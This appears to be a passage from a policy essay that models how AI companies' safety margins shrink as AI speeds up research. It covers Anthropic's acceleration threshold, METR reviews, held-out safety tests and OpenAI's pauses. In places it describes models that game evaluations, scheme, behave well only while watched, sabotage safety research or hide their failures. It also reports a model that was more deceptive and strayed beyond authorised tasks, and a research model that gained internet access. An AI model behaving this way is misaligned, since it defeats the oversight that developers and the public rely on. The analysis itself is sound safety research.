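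Research speed mainly raises c, though it also raises s where safety work has a score. Oversight skills raise s. Situational awareness and honesty affect how accurately a company can measure its margin.

### When the measured margin is wrong

Nobody can observe the true margin directly, so a company estimates it from tests. Flawed validators can make that estimate too high. If the tests overstate the margin by six months, a company with a true margin of six months will believe it has twelve.

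| Pace of capabilities | Pace of safety | True margin runs out | Measured margin runs out | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| 3 | 1 | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |

The measured margin falls at the same rate as the true one, so watching the trend would not reveal the error. An independent test could reveal it at any time. Without one, the first sign would probably be a failure after the true margin had run out. If capabilities improved at twice the old pace while safety stayed at the old pace, that failure could come in month seven, when the tests still showed a margin of five months. If the models hid their failures, the company might notice nothing even in month twelve.

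The error may also grow. Suppose the tests are accurate at first and show a margin of one year, but a loop then optimises the safety scores. Measured safety now advances at 1.5 times the old pace, while real safety still advances at the old pace. If capabilities advance at twice the old pace, the true margin runs out after 12 months. At that point the measured margin is still six months and won't reach zero for another year.

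Evaluation awareness could produce this kind of growing error, since a model that gets better at recognising tests may look safer without being safer. If a company's models gain evaluation awareness before oversight skills, its safety margin may be shrinking and its estimate of that margin may be getting less accurate.

### Jumps and thresholds

Progress may be uneven. If one new model brings half a year's progress at once, a one-year margin shrinks to six months. The pace may also increase, and Cotra argues that this acceleration could compound because more capable models speed up the research that produces the next ones. If capabilities start at twice the old pace and the pace doubles every year, while safety stays at the old pace, a one-year margin lasts about eight months, instead of the twelve it would last if capabilities stayed at twice the old pace.

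Safety research may have a threshold of its own. Carlsmith focuses on a milestone called an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Suppose capabilities advance at twice the old pace throughout, while safety advances at the old pace until a company reaches this milestone and at three times the old pace afterwards. If the company starts with a one-year margin and reaches the milestone in month 9, it still has three months of margin, which then begins to grow. If it reaches the milestone in month 15, the margin has already been negative for three months and stays negative until month 18.

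Carlsmith expects that an AI capable of causing a loss of control could also do expert-level alignment research. Someone will therefore probably have a system capable of such research before control is lost. The difficulty is getting the system to do the research safely when it may be scheming or when people cannot judge the results.

A single margin also hides differences between dangers. A company might have good safeguards against criminals misusing a model but poor ones against the model sabotaging research, in which case the smaller margin matters more. A margin can also reach zero without a disaster following. Below zero, the company no longer has good reason to expect its methods to work, though they might.

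### Anthropic's early-warning threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous capabilities, includes an early-warning threshold for the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of baseline progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1 because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, which is much easier to reach.

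In its public August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

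METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Low risk is compatible with having crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns how fast the frontier advances, while the risk depends on the safety margin. A company with a large margin can move quickly for a while at low risk, but moving quickly leaves it less time to correct mistakes.

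Anthropic changed its position on 10 November, when, according to Zinner, it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had reported that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Anthropic did not identify the future models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

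If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, its announcement came almost four months late. At twice the old pace, capabilities would have advanced in that time as much as they previously did in nearly eight months. Allowing the company to act on forecasts should shorten such delays, since an acceleration shows up in benchmark trends only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it occurred. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, particularly since Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

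Outside review can still correct a company's account. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, and expected the company to revise the public report accordingly. But review takes time, and by METR's November review the July models were nearly four months old. Brinsa points out that a model may be helping to build its successor during such a delay, while the public knows only about the previous generation.

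### New validators and tests kept in reserve

One response is to build validators for the skills that loops neglect. Carlsmith is most hopeful about alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Agents could do a large amount of this work, including studies of how models generalise from tasks that people can judge to tasks they cannot. The results could help people assess conceptual research that no experiment can settle, such as an argument that a new kind of system is safe.

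This requires experts to write tasks and check answers, and the methods may not work for harder research. Carlsmith doubts that AI assistance could let ordinary crowd workers judge new research in string theory. When people can't judge a result, they can examine the process that produced it, as readers do when they trust a textbook because of who wrote and reviewed it. But a scheming AI could make the process look trustworthy by behaving well whenever people were studying it.

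Another response is to keep held-out tests for safety. The company cannot use these tests to improve its models, and each use of a test reveals some information about it. A test that returns only "pass" or "fail" reveals at most one bit per use, but ten such answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities. The company therefore needs a steady supply of new tests, with different weaknesses from the old ones so that they don't miss the same problems.

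Critics of safety benchmarks object that a good benchmark soon becomes another target. This can happen even if a company never trains on the benchmark, because developers may keep changing a model until it passes. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra shows how the pressure to do this could arise. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

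This is good evidence that a safety test can stop a release despite the commercial cost. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. A successor's pass is strong evidence of improvement if some of the tests played no part in repairing the fault. If developers used the same tests to find the fault, guide the repair and approve the release, the result might partly reflect what they had learned about the tests.

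The reply to the objection is that optimising for a safety benchmark can also make a model safer. For example, the methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner's agents found also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. A company can train on one set of tests and estimate its margin with another. If the training score rises by 40 points and the held-out score by 10, it should base its estimate on the 10. The reply is convincing for failures that people can test in several independent ways. It is much weaker for how a model behaves when it has a real chance to seize power, because every safe test of that is artificial.

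### More compute and earlier access

Companies could also give safety researchers more computing power or let them use new models first. Carlsmith warns that even an AI capable of expert alignment research would not be enough if a company gave it too little time, computing power or staff.

Cotra's simple model, in which the pace of research grows with the square root of experimental compute, gives a rough estimate of how much shifting compute to safety would slow capabilities. Suppose safety research gets 5% of a company's experimental compute and capabilities research gets the other 95%. Doubling the safety share to 10% would make safety research 1.41 times as fast and slow algorithmic progress in capabilities by only 2.7%. If capabilities advanced at twice the old pace and safety research stayed at the old pace, a one-year margin would last 12 months. The faster safety research alone would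 extend that to about 20 months.

The benefit of extra compute may be smaller. The forecaster who ranked ten research areas judged that safety research depends more on labour and less on compute than capabilities research does. More compute is little use to a team without a good experiment to run. Much of it might also go to benchmarks that already have scores, because agents can use it there without waiting for people.

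Earlier access to new models would instead give safety teams more labour. If they had each new model for three months before other teams, they could use it to test the company's oversight methods and look for flaws in the model. This would delay the company's capabilities research, so the company may resist it when rivals are close behind. Researchers also understand the newest model least, and it could sabotage the work if it were scheming, so early access helps most while the safety margin is still positive.

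### Measuring safety and capabilities separately

A company cannot estimate how quickly its safety margin is changing if it measures only how much AI speeds up research overall. Suppose two thirds of its researchers work on capabilities and become 2.4 times as productive, while the other third work on safety and become 1.2 times as productive. The average gain is twofold, but that figure doesn't show the difference between the two groups.

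In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track the two kinds of research separately. They note that little data exists on whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and others. They also propose measuring the extent of automation and its effect on oversight.

| Question | Metrics that take less effort | Metrics that take more effort |
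|---|---|---|
| Is AI speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research? | Tests of AI on research tasks; staff surveys | Randomised trials comparing people and AI |
| Is oversight keeping up? | Use of AI in high-stakes decisions; how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Records of AI subverting the research process; later reviews of how well oversight worked |
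| How much of the research has the company automated? | Number of researchers; division of computing power; share of spending that goes on capital | How researchers spend their time |

The central quantity for oversight is the oversight gap, Chan and colleagues' term for the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Suppose reviewers check 80 of every 100 changes to a company's code. If agents make 400 changes in the same time and the reviewers still check 80, the unchecked share rises from one fifth to four fifths. But automation could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and other AI systems can monitor them continuously. Researchers who no longer write code also have more time for review, though the company may ask them to work on capabilities instead.

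These metrics work best together. Greater use of AI in important decisions may be harmless, but Chan and colleagues regard it as a serious concern if more defects are also being found in AI-generated work. Some metrics are weak on their own. Staff surveys are easy to run, but people in METR's early 2025 experiment greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. Safety productivity is particularly hard to define, because a team could publish twice as many papers without raising the safety range.

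Publishing such figures could also help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could collect sensitive figures confidentially and publish industry totals. That would protect trade secrets, but industry-wide figures could hide a company whose margin was nearly gone.

### Slowing down

Slowing capabilities research extends the margin directly, as long as safety research continues. After the July 2026 shutdown of its training service, OpenAI paused some of its work twice. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its frontier training now runs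 without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

The September pause lasted 11 days. If capabilities research moves at twice its old pace and safety research at its old pace, a company loses a day of margin every day. If it stops capabilities research completely and continues safety research, it gains a day instead, so an 11-day pause would leave it about 22 days better off than not pausing. The real gain was probably smaller, because OpenAI paused only part of its research and also stopped evaluations, which safety work needs. Better containment may have mattered more than the extra days.

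Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra protected the public from that model but didn't lower OpenAI's capability frontier, since the company had already built the model. A company that holds back releases but keeps training stronger models can still use up its safety margin internally, where outsiders are less likely to notice.

A longer slowdown by one company could also let its rivals take the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic as saying that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively. But Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic would slow down or pause only if other leading companies verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it does not automate its own research.

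Anthropic's argument is strongest when the rivals who would take the lead have smaller safety margins. It is weaker when Anthropic's own models are the most dangerous, because a pause would then delay the main source of risk even if others caught up later. The condition also requires companies to verify one another's pace, which would be hard if they all redacted as much as Anthropic did from METR's assessment.
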